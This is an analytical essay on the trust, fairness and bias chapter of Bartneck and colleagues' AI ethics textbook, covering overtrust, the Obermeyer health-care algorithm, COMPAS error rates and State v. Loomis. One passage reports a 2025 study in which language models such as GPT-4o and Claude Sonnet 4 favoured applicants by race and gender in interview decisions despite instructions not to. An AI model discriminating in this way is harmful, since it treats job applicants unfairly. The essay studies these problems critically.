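# Trust, fairness and bias in "An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI" by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues

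## The textbook and its definition of trust in machines

*An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2021) is a short open-access textbook by Christoph Bartneck, Christoph Lütge, Alan Wagner and Sean Welsh. They wrote it for university students, policy makers and professionals, and hoped most adults could follow it. The fourth of its twelve chapters, "Trust and Fairness in AI Systems", is about why people accept or refuse a machine's help, and what a machine must be like for their trust to make sense.

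The four authors come from different fields. Bartneck, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, has a background in industrial design and human-computer interaction and studies how people treat robots as if they were human. Lütge holds a chair of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich and directs its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Wagner teaches aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University and researches robots that deceive and ways to represent trust in software. Welsh worked as a software engineer before earning a doctorate in philosophy at Canterbury. The book credits chapter 4 to all four and does not attribute individual passages.

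Bartneck and colleagues wrote the first version of the book in five days, from 2 to 6 February 2019, at the National University of Singapore. They used a "book sprint", in which a facilitator helps a group produce a whole book in a few days. A European Commission project supported the work. The German edition, *Ethik in KI und Robotik* (2019), came out first, published by Hanser on 7 October 2019. It has ten chapters, the third of which covers trust and fairness. Bartneck (2020), in *New book available*, announced Springer's English edition on 12 August 2020. This edition adds a closing chapter on national strategy and a remark about employment before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the group evidently kept working on the book after Singapore.

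In the English book, chapter 4 follows two introductory chapters, one on AI and one on ethics. Later chapters cover liability, business risk, psychology and privacy, then particular uses of AI from health care to war. Chapter 4 is about ten pages long, and its account of trust takes up only the first few.

### Vulnerability and uncertainty

Bartneck and colleagues begin with two examples of trust. A parent trusts a babysitter, who might neglect the children. Someone else trusts Facebook or Google with personal data, which the company might sell to a firm that wants to manipulate its customers. In both cases the person who trusts is open to harm, which the authors call vulnerability. They say trust also requires uncertainty, because a parent who knew beforehand how the evening would go would not need to trust the babysitter.

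The textbook takes its formal definition of trust from Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*, a review by two engineers at the University of Iowa of research on why people rely on automatic systems too much or too little. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. The textbook's quotation omits the word "characterized", but the meaning is still clear.

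A more serious loss is the material that surrounds the definition in the original. Lee and See call it a simple definition that needs elaborating, and the first thing they add is a standard for judging whether trust is appropriate. They compare how much a person trusts a system with how capable the system is:

- Where trust exceeds capability, they speak of overtrust, which leads people to misuse the system.
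- Where trust falls short of capability, they speak of distrust, which leads people to leave a useful system alone.
- Where the two match, trust is calibrated.

Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another example, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also ask how precisely a person's trust matches what a system can do. Trust might hardly change when a system becomes much better or worse, or it might cover the whole machine when only one of its functions deserves it.

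Bartneck and colleagues cite the same review when they state that users calibrate their trust according to factors such as reliability. They present calibration as something users simply do, whereas Lee and See describe it as something users may do well or badly, and devote much of their review to how users do it badly. Chapter 4 has no term for overtrust, and the weakness of its closing argument seems to stem from this.

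Bartneck and colleagues distinguish trust in people from trust in machines. They write that someone who trusts another person knows that the other's actions could hurt them. With an AI system, it is unclear whether the machine is making its own decision or following a script. People also have long experience of other people, which gives them expectations about norms and values. Passengers may trust a pilot to land the aircraft, for instance. This experience may be useless or even misleading with a robot. The warning is consistent with the research that Lee and See collected, in which people respond to computers socially, much as they would to human partners.

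The chapter also confuses trust in machines with other kinds of trust, since several of its examples concern companies and governments more than machines. To show that trust matters for acceptance, it describes European customers who felt uneasy about American cloud storage because the Patriot Act lets the US government demand access to stored data. After the European Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor agreements on data transfer in 2015, several storage companies opened data centres in Europe to win those customers back. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) sorts the literature partly by what people trust and identifies three objects: the technology, the organisation that builds or runs it, and the laws and institutions that keep both in check. The cloud customers worried about the organisation and the laws, not about whether the storage worked.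 This distinction matters for a chapter on trust in machines because a company can repair this kind of distrust by storing the data elsewhere, without changing the machine.

### Functional and ethical elements

Bartneck and colleagues divide trust in machines into a functional part, roughly whether the machine does its job dependably, and an ethical part, roughly whether it treats people as it should. They add that culture affects how people see robots and how readily people follow a robot's recommendations.

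The functional part takes up only a few sentences and rests mainly on a 2011 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) by Peter Hancock and colleagues on trust between humans and robots. They examined 29 empirical studies. Ten qualified for an analysis of correlations, which yielded 69 effect sizes, and eleven for an analysis of experiments, which yielded 47. Across all factors, the average correlation with trust was +0.26, which is modest. In the experiments, changing a factor shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations on average, which is fairly large. The robot's performance had a correlation of +0.34 with trust, while attributes such as its appearance had a correlation near zero (+0.03). The environment played a moderate role.

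Bartneck and colleagues report this as showing that performance and reliability are the dominant factors in whether a person trusts a machine. That is a fair summary of Hancock's results, but ten or eleven studies are few to support so general a claim, and all of them predate the systems most readers now have in mind. A later meta-analysis by Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues, which appeared in print in 2023, drew on 65 articles about trust in AI, covering chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Reliability again predicted trust, as did characteristics of the person and the situation, and anthropomorphism, meaning how human the system seems. Kaplan's group pointed out that some of the factors they identified have no bearing on how well the AI performs. If so, performance is one strong influence among several, and a system can gain trust for reasons unrelated to how well it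 works.

For the ethical part, the textbook adopts five principles: non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good), autonomy, justice and explicability. The list comes from AI4People, a European group whose 2018 paper had thirteen authors, including Luciano Floridi as first author and Lütge. The group compared six existing sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that most of them fitted the first four, which were long familiar from medical ethics. It added explicability, which covers both whether people can understand a system and whether someone answers for it. The textbook does not defend the list against alternatives, such as the four principles in the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, which leave out beneficence. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lists those four as human autonomy,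 prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

The textbook illustrates the first three principles with a mixed set of examples. For non-maleficence, it discusses bullying on social networks and hate speech, including the German law of 2017 under which platforms can be fined up to 50 million euros for failing to remove certain content within a week. People do these harms to each other through a platform, and the book leaves AI's part in them vague. Its examples of beneficence are fewer deaths on the road, robotic care for the elderly, telemedicine in remote areas, smart electricity grids, the protection of endangered species and individual teaching. The pages on autonomy are the liveliest. Patients may refuse a blood transfusion, and Sherpas may accept the danger of avalanches on Everest for five times what farm work pays, so a machine that respects people must let them take some risks,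 provided they know what the risks are. It should still refuse a child's order to pull a sister's hair. Bartneck and colleagues would also hesitate over a euthanasia robot, which might fail to notice mental illness.

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, reviewed roughly a hundred guidelines and complained that they use "trustworthy" to cover nearly everything anyone considers good, so the word no longer guides anyone's work. She also found that most of them overlook uncertainty and vulnerability. Bartneck and colleagues do better on the second point because they start from vulnerability, but the first complaint applies to them too. A patient deciding whether to believe a diagnostic program has no obvious reason to care whether AI also protects endangered species. Under Lee and See's definition, the relevant question is whether this system will help this person, but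 several of the textbook's beneficence examples are about whether AI is good for the world.

### The argument from business incentives

In the conclusion of the chapter the authors tie trust, ethics and commerce together. Set out step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who are free to choose will accept a system that they trust, find useful and can afford.
2. Businesses want people to accept their systems.
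3. So businesses have an incentive to make systems that people trust.
4. People trust a system only if they are confident that it will do them good, will not harm them, will leave their autonomy intact, will act justly within its field and can explain itself.
5. So businesses have an incentive to make systems that meet the five principles.

Bartneck and colleagues state step 3 explicitly but leave the reader to infer step 5. They come close to stating step 5 in chapter 6, where they call ethical responsibility a competitive advantage and cite studies on profits, risk management and customer satisfaction. Those studies concern corporate responsibility in general, so they support the claim about AI only indirectly.

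Step 1 depends on people being able to stop using a system. Knowles and colleagues distinguish the users of an AI system from its subjects, the people whom its recommendations affect and who generally cannot stop using it. A bank that buys software to sort loan applications is a user and can switch to another seller, while the applicant is a subject and may not know that the software exists. Market pressure therefore pushes the seller to satisfy the bank. The cases of bias later in the chapter, from credit, health care and the courts, mostly concern people in the applicant's position.

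The larger gap lies between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 is about the user's confidence, while step 5 is about what the system is really like. Connecting them requires the premise that people's confidence at least roughly follows the facts. If a friendly voice or a human-looking face can produce the same confidence for less money, a business has an incentive to use one.

The book itself gives evidence against that premise three chapters later. In section 7.1.2, "Misplaced Trust in AI", Bartneck and colleagues write that users may trust a robot too much. Computers have had a reputation for honesty since the Eliza experiments of the 1960s, in which people talked to a simple chat program, and some drivers follow their navigation devices into dangerous or illegal places. The section also cites a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette, Wagner and colleagues, in which participants followed an obviously incompetent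 robot during a fire evacuation. The book does not give the experiment's figures, which are striking.

Robinette's group ran the experiment in a real building, where each participant first followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them properly and the other half badly. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and a fire alarm went off. The same robot stood outside the room, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked door the participant had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the researchers made the robot's failures worse. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave by the route they knew.

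Twenty-six people is a small sample, and participants may have assumed that no university would send them into real danger, in which case they were trusting the experimenters as much as the robot. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour and has other causes too, such as lack of time. Robinette's group observed people in a hurry relying on a robot, and those people may not have trusted it. But the business argument is about acceptance, which is also behaviour, so the result counts against it either way, because users accepted a robot they had just seen perform badly.

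People can also trust machines too little. In research that Knowles and colleagues review, people who saw an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm sooner than in the human. Reinhardt adds that being trustworthy is not enough to establish trust, because the other party still has to grant it. A company could meet all five principles and still lose its customers after one visible error.

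The argument is plausible where users can see failures soon after they happen, understand them and switch to a competitor, because a business that harms its users will then probably lose customers. Elsewhere, businesses have an incentive to appear trustworthy, whether or not they are. The remedy in section 7.1.2 is for a robot to track how certain its results are and tell the user in a meaningful way. This is calibrated trust, though the section doesn't use the term, and it would have been a better basis for chapter 4 than the appeal to markets.

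### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers think the whole discussion rests on a mistake. People rely on seat belts and heating systems, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by one. On a common view, trust is reliance plus something more, such as a belief in the other's goodwill or sense of obligation. Zanotti and colleagues set out the objection that follows:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or respects moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
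2. AI systems have no motives, no goodwill and no moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion implies that AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the concept of trustworthiness does not apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European expert group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", and Mark Ryan proposed in 2020 that people should speak of reliable AI instead.

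Bartneck and colleagues do not discuss the objection, but the definition they use, from Lee and See, offers one answer. It requires only an attitude about what the agent will do for a person's goals, not goodwill, so anyone who accepts it would reject the first premise. But it then becomes hard to say how trusting a machine differs from expecting it to work. Zanotti and colleagues raise this difficulty against every account that explains trust by performance alone.

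Bartneck and colleagues reply by allowing two notions, trust between people and trust in AI, with a common core. Both notions require reliability and an ethical side, and both kinds of trust give some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. Between people, the ethical side is goodwill or obligation. For AI, it includes fairness, respect for autonomy, transparency and human oversight, none of which requires the machine to have a mind. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer very well in tests but performs worse on dark skin because dark skin was underrepresented in the training data. Describing the program only as reliable would leave out this disparity, which patients have good reason to care about.

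The account by Zanotti and colleagues fits the textbook well. Its common core includes the vulnerability and uncertainty with which chapter 4 begins, and the textbook divides trust into functional and ethical elements almost as they do. A sceptic can still object that they have kept the word "trust" by changing its meaning. They anticipate this objection and reply that they are drawing a useful distinction. That is reasonable, but it does more to show that people may use the word this way than that they must.

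The harder worry is that if a machine can be trustworthy, the people who built it may find it easier to avoid responsibility. Zanotti and colleagues argue that widening "reliability" to include ethical requirements would be worse, because it invites engineers to treat ethics as one more design specification. They may be right, but people put every item on the ethical side of their list into a system or maintain it around the system. When one of those items fails, the patient with the missed diagnosis will want to talk to one of those people.

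## Bias and fairness in credit, health care and the courts

The textbook's fourth principle, justice, requires AI to act "in a just and unbiased way". Bartneck and colleagues don't define bias or fairness, although fairness is in the chapter's title. In all their cases, the complaint is that a system systematically treats some groups worse than others, which can serve as a working definition of bias.

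Bartneck and colleagues explain why they do not define justice. Philosophers disagree about moral theory, so nobody can give a machine a general definition. But people agree about many practical cases. When a task is narrow, the relevant information is available and the law is clear, a designer can use the law as the standard, and a machine can then make some specific moral decisions.

One of the figures behind this argument is wrong. According to the chapter, about a quarter of philosophers favour deontology (the ethics of duties), about a quarter consequentialism (the ethics of outcomes) and about a third virtue ethics (the ethics of character). Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, surveyed 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments and found 25.9%, 23.6% and 18.2%. Another 32.3% gave some other answer, such as "undecided", and the textbook's figure for virtue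 ethics seems to come from this group. The error barely affects the argument, because no theory comes near a majority in either set of figures. That was still true in 2020, when 37% of respondents in PhilPeople's *Survey Results* chose virtue ethics, including those who also chose other theories, and 25% chose it alone.

The second half of the argument is the doubtful one, because the chapter's cases of bias come from lending, medicine and criminal justice, which are full of narrow tasks and detailed law.

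### Credit and neighbourhood data

Banks in several countries use AI to pre-sort credit applications, which is faster and lets them draw on more information. Bartneck and colleagues warn that an application usually gives the applicant's neighbourhood, and that a bank which combines this with other data may become biased against people from certain areas. They cite no study showing this, but it is plausible. If borrowers in one district have repaid less often than others, a system trained on those records may mark down everyone who lives there, including people who have never missed a payment. If most residents belong to one ethnic group, the system will treat that group worse even without data on ethnicity. Section 8.3.3 has a similar remark about car insurers, who sort drivers into risk classes by their driving data.

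Deleting the address would not be enough, because the repayment records can be biased too. A 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's data science course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, gives an example. Some employers discriminate against disabled people, who then find it harder to repay loans. A bank could satisfy one popular definition of fairness by lending to the same share of good payers with and without a disability, but the employers' discrimination would still affect who became a good payer.

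### The health-care algorithm

The chapter's best evidence is a health care study, oddly placed under the heading "Determining Creditworthiness". In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and predictions and the patients' later medical records, access that outsiders rarely get. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital.

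The bias arises as follows:

1. The hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest health needs, on the assumption that they will benefit most.
2. Need is hard to measure, so the manufacturer uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the one that matters. The proxy is the patient's total medical cost in the coming year.
3. The algorithm predicts that cost from the previous year's insurance claims. It does not use race.
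4. Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, by $1,801 a year on average among people with the same number of chronic illnesses.
5. So a Black patient has to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

At the score where the hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme (the top 3%), Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the flagged group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't known in advance, so 46.5% is more of a benchmark than a target. When the researchers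 trained a new algorithm to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its highest-risk group was Black, compared with 14.1% for an algorithm trained in the same way to predict cost.

Doctors made the final decision on many patients, but this raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random choice among patients with similar scores.

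Bartneck and colleagues explain the mechanism correctly but leave out all the numbers. They also attribute the cost gap to poverty alone, saying that poor patients may lack transport or childcare, or be unable to leave work. Obermeyer and colleagues add causes that involve race directly, including how doctors perceive Black patients and how much Black patients trust the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when the researchers assigned them a Black doctor. This is a significant omission in a chapter about trust, because patients who distrust the health system use it less and so cost less, and the algorithm then ranks them as needing less care.

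The book's account also omits the repair. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost but otherwise kept the same method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### COMPAS in Broward County

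COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, partly from a questionnaire. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), reporters at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, accused the tool of bias against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method.

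The textbook introduces COMPAS as a tool for deciding whether "an inmate gets released on probation". Broward County mainly used it to decide whether to hold or release people before trial. ProPublica discarded the scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 of 18,610 people. The difference in use matters morally because a wrong score could keep someone in jail who had not yet been convicted of the charge.

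For its main comparison, ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk" and checked who was arrested again within two years. The percentages below come from its counts. The base rate is the share of a group that was arrested again. The false positive rate is the share of people not arrested again whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people arrested again whom it had labelled low risk.

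| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk labels that were right | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. The company preferred predictive parity, which requires a high-risk label to be right equally often in every group. By that measure, COMPAS does fairly well on race, with 63% against 59%. It does worse on sex, since 61% of men with a high score reoffended but only 48% of women. Northpointe had a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

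*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a mistake in the data. ProPublica had dropped people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for a full two years, but had kept people with a new arrest even if it could not. This raised the base rate from about 36% to 45% and made the labels look right more often than they were. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only from people without a new arrest and the second only from people with one. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds.

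Bartneck and colleagues give none of these error rates, but they cite a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Labelling everybody low risk would have been right for 55% of the people in ProPublica's data. The textbook does not mention the study's findings that people recruited online, with no particular expertise, did about as well as COMPAS from a short description of each defendant, and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did too. It also omits the finding that the recruits' errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, even when the description did not mention race.

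### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

The textbook calls Northpointe's reply "a highly technical argument" and quotes a 2017 result by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that if base rates differ between groups, a tool with predictive parity cannot also give those groups equal false positive and false negative rates. It does not explain why the result holds. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and applies to any yes-or-no prediction, not only those in Broward County.

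A group has N people and a base rate p. FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct.

1. In this group pN people will reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them high risk.
2. Those correct labels make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels. The number of wrong labels is therefore (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
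3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong labels divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ between them, and that factor depends only on the base rate. So the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, except in extreme cases such as a tool whose high-risk labels are never wrong.

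Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 300 | 120 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

In both groups, a high-risk label is right 60% of the time, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. But people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as their counterparts in group B. A court could lower the share of these people who are labeled high-risk in group A to 10% and keep the group's labels right 60% of the time, but the tool would then miss 85% of the group's reoffenders.

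ProPublica's counts fit the formula and show how much of the gap in Broward County comes from base rates. The first factor is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants, which by itself would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the White rate. The actual ratio was 1.9. Northpointe was right that some gap was unavoidable if its labels were to mean the same for everyone, but the theorem did not require a gap that large.

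It also leaves open which measure should take priority. A judge wants a label to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the risk of being wrongly labelled. The "clear laws" in the chapter's argument do not obviously help, since a general ban on discrimination does not specify which error rate to use.

Another problem is that the base rates count arrests rather than crimes. Obermeyer and colleagues mention that measured crime partly reflects how closely the police watch a group. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates, and Northpointe's defence is weaker. ProPublica's data are not enough to determine how large that part is.

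### Accuracy, blindness and "what is the case"

Bartneck and colleagues conclude that countermeasures are often hard to devise and that fairness may reduce accuracy. It does in their worked example, where equal false positive rates mean missing more reoffenders. In the health-care case, however, the algorithm that predicted chronic conditions was more accurate about health, which was the programme's purpose, than the one that predicted cost. The patients it selected accounted for more of the chronic illness (14.8% against 10.5%), though for less of the total spending (12.1% against 16.5%). It therefore seems worth checking what accuracy measures before accepting a trade-off.

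The chapter also reports an argument by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that hiding race from an algorithm may do harm, because the same information can mean different things in different groups. For example, a test score may understate the ability of students from worse schools, and an algorithm cannot correct for this without data on the group. They propose letting the algorithm predict as accurately as it can and addressing fairness afterwards, for instance by setting different thresholds. The health-care algorithm partly supports their argument, since it was biased even without access to race. But including race would hardly have helped, because the bias came from the choice to predict cost, and the cost predictions were already about right for both groups.

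Language models make it even harder to keep decisions blind to race and gender, because a name or a college can reveal them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) had several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, decide which job applicants to interview. A simple instruction not to discriminate, which earlier studies had suggested was enough, stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details such as the company's name and a demand to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the direction of the bias shows why it is risky to assume in advance whom a system will disadvantage.

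The weakest piece of advice is that data should reflect "what is the case", as otherwise they will not be very useful. But accurate data can record past injustice. Kusner and Loftus give the example of previous offences, which may reflect racial bias in policing even when every entry is correct. The health-care case is a clearer example. The bills were real and the algorithm predicted them well, and Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

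On a charitable reading, the textbook's advice refers to the facts that matter, in this case illness. The advice is then sound, but somebody still has to decide which facts matter. Bartneck and colleagues give the example a page or so earlier but do not connect it to the advice.

### Whether fairness earns trust

The chapter assumes, without citing evidence, that people must believe a system is just before they will trust it. Alessa Angerschmid and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making*, tested a similar claim in an online study with invented decisions about health insurance and medical treatment. Participants trusted the system less when they learned that its fairness was low, but high fairness did not raise their trust. If this also holds outside a survey, a company can lose trust by being unfair but gains little by being fairer than people already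 expect.

People have to find out first, though. Like many loan applicants, a patient whom the health-care algorithm passed over would probably never have heard of it. The manufacturer took up the problem after outside researchers brought it their results. Section 6.2.1 of the textbook describes a similar case in face recognition, where a campaign of "testing, naming and shaming" made commercial systems much better at recognising women and minorities. In both cases the pressure came from people who had tested the product. Obermeyer's group could explain the bias only because it had data that companies normally keep private.

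## Explanation as a condition of trust

The fifth principle, explicability, requires that people can find out why an AI system reached its result. It combines intelligibility, which means that people can understand how the system works, with accountability, which means that someone is responsible for it. A system can have one without the other, as when a hospital takes full responsibility for a diagnostic program that nobody understands.

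The chapter first says that the people who use a system or whose interests it affects should be able to make sense of how it made a decision. A few lines later, it requires only that somebody, "even if only an experienced programmer", understands the system and can explain it to judges, juries and users. This second standard is much easier to meet, but it changes whom people have to trust, because a defendant who cannot follow the system has to believe the programmer.

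### Why the authors reject full transparency

Bartneck and colleagues use "transparency" to mean publishing a system's code, and they give two reasons for not demanding full transparency. Laypeople could not read millions of lines of code, and even experts would struggle. Publishing the code might also help competitors and so discourage investment.

The first reason is correct about the person affected, since someone turned down by a bank learns nothing from source code. But other people can read the code for her, and sometimes they can uncover bias from data without it, as Obermeyer's group and ProPublica did. So the first reason is an argument against offering code to the public as an explanation, but not against giving researchers access to data. It also depends on the software being complicated, and a formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS.

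The second reason describes a real interest of the seller, but the person who needs the explanation is usually someone else. It also supports a weaker conclusion than the authors draw, because a company can show a trade secret to a judge or a regulator without showing it to competitors.

### The argument from justification

The chapter's main argument for explicability is about what people owe each other when they make serious decisions. With the implicit steps filled in, it runs:

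1. Some decisions are morally charged and may come before a judge.
2. Whoever makes such a decision must be able to explain it, and may have to justify it.
3. Nobody can base a moral justification on an inscrutable system.
4. So a system that people use for such decisions must not be inscrutable.
5. So people should trust a system with such decisions only if it is explicable.

Bartneck and colleagues report one opposing view, which they attribute to the technology writer David Weinberger (2018). Some people do not mind inscrutable systems because they can test them, and they see no need to know how a system works if it works in practice. Bartneck and colleagues accept this for many applications, but not for decisions that a court might review.

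Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and its results justified prescribing it. If good results can justify using a drug, they can presumably justify using a program, in which case step 3 is false as it stands.

Testing has limits, though, because it measures success against a standard that may be the wrong one. The health-care algorithm would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs. Good average accuracy also doesn't show that a tool is right in a particular case. A defendant who hears that a tool is right about two times in three still doesn't know whether it is right about him, and he needs to know that to contest the result.

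Steps 2 and 3 also blur the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. A causal explanation identifies what produced the decision, while a justification gives reasons for thinking it right. "The system rejected you because of your neighbourhood" may be a complete and accurate explanation, but it justifies nothing. People, by contrast, can often justify decisions whose causes nobody can fully explain. Bartneck and colleagues mention a few pages earlier that human moral intuition is often called a "black box". Yet a judge can justify a sentence by citing the facts and the law, although nobody knows what happened in the judge's brain, so hidden inner workings do not rule out justification.

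People expect a judge to give reasons that others can check and, on appeal, reject. Someone who uses an AI system could also give such reasons, provided they are sound without the system's output. Step 3 therefore seems right only where the output is the main reason for the decision and nobody can show that it is a good reason. Causal explanations still matter because the stated reasons may not be the real ones. For example, a lender can give a respectable reason for a refusal that in fact depended on race.

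### Log files and flight recorders

Bartneck and colleagues propose log files to provide accountability "at its most basic". They compare these files to an aircraft's flight recorder, which survives a crash and helps investigators find the root cause and assign blame.

A log might record the input data, the software version, the output and whether a person overrode it. An investigator could then establish what happened and perhaps rerun the decision with one detail changed. This is useful material for a causal explanation, but somebody still has to construct one. For a large neural network, a complete log of the calculation would be a very long list of numbers. A log also contains no justification for the decision. In the health-care case, every entry would have shown the algorithm working as its manufacturer intended.

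The comparison also leaves out the people who read the recorder. Airlines must carry one by law, and independent investigators examine it after a crash. They are not supposed to apportion blame or liability either, because Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. When a company keeps logs only for itself, no independent investigator examines them, and nobody outside the company can hold it to account.

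### State v. Loomis

The chapter ends its discussion with a court case about COMPAS that seems to go against its own argument. It calls the case "Loomis versus Wisconsin" and Eric Loomis the plaintiff, but the caption of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) lists the state as plaintiff and Loomis as the defendant who appealed. The chapter's name for the case probably comes from the next stage, which SCOTUSblog lists as *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court in October 2016, and it declined to hear the case the following year.

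Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. His two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

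Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. He objected that COMPAS scores people using group data and their sex, but his best-known complaint was about secrecy. He could not check whether his score was accurate because Northpointe treats how COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret.

Loomis lost 7–0 in the Wisconsin Supreme Court, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports. In response to his complaint about secrecy, the court said that he had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including how often the police had arrested him (12 times). He could correct any mistakes and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

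This answer doesn't fully address the complaint. Loomis could check the inputs and the output, which is roughly what a log file would have given him, but not the calculation itself. If COMPAS gave some factor far too much weight, correcting his answers would not have revealed it.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores, and more tightly than the chapter reports. Bartneck and colleagues mention only that a judge may not base a sentence on the scores alone. Under the ruling:

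- Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- A score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
- Judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- The sentencing report must carry written warnings, among them that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about how COMPAS treats minority offenders.

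So the court left it to the judge to justify the sentence with reasons that would be sufficient without the score. This position is coherent, and it shows how a court can tolerate an unexplained score in a morally charged decision, but it leaves the purpose of the score unclear. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the score's secrecy did Loomis no harm, but the score also contributed nothing. If the score did change the sentence, part of the sentence depended on something that nobody in the courtroom could explain. The judge's statement doesn't settle the question, because he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people often misjudge what influenced them.

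Two justices were uneasy enough to write separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack insisted that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson recalled that the court had repeatedly asked both sides at the hearing how COMPAS works, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's objection.

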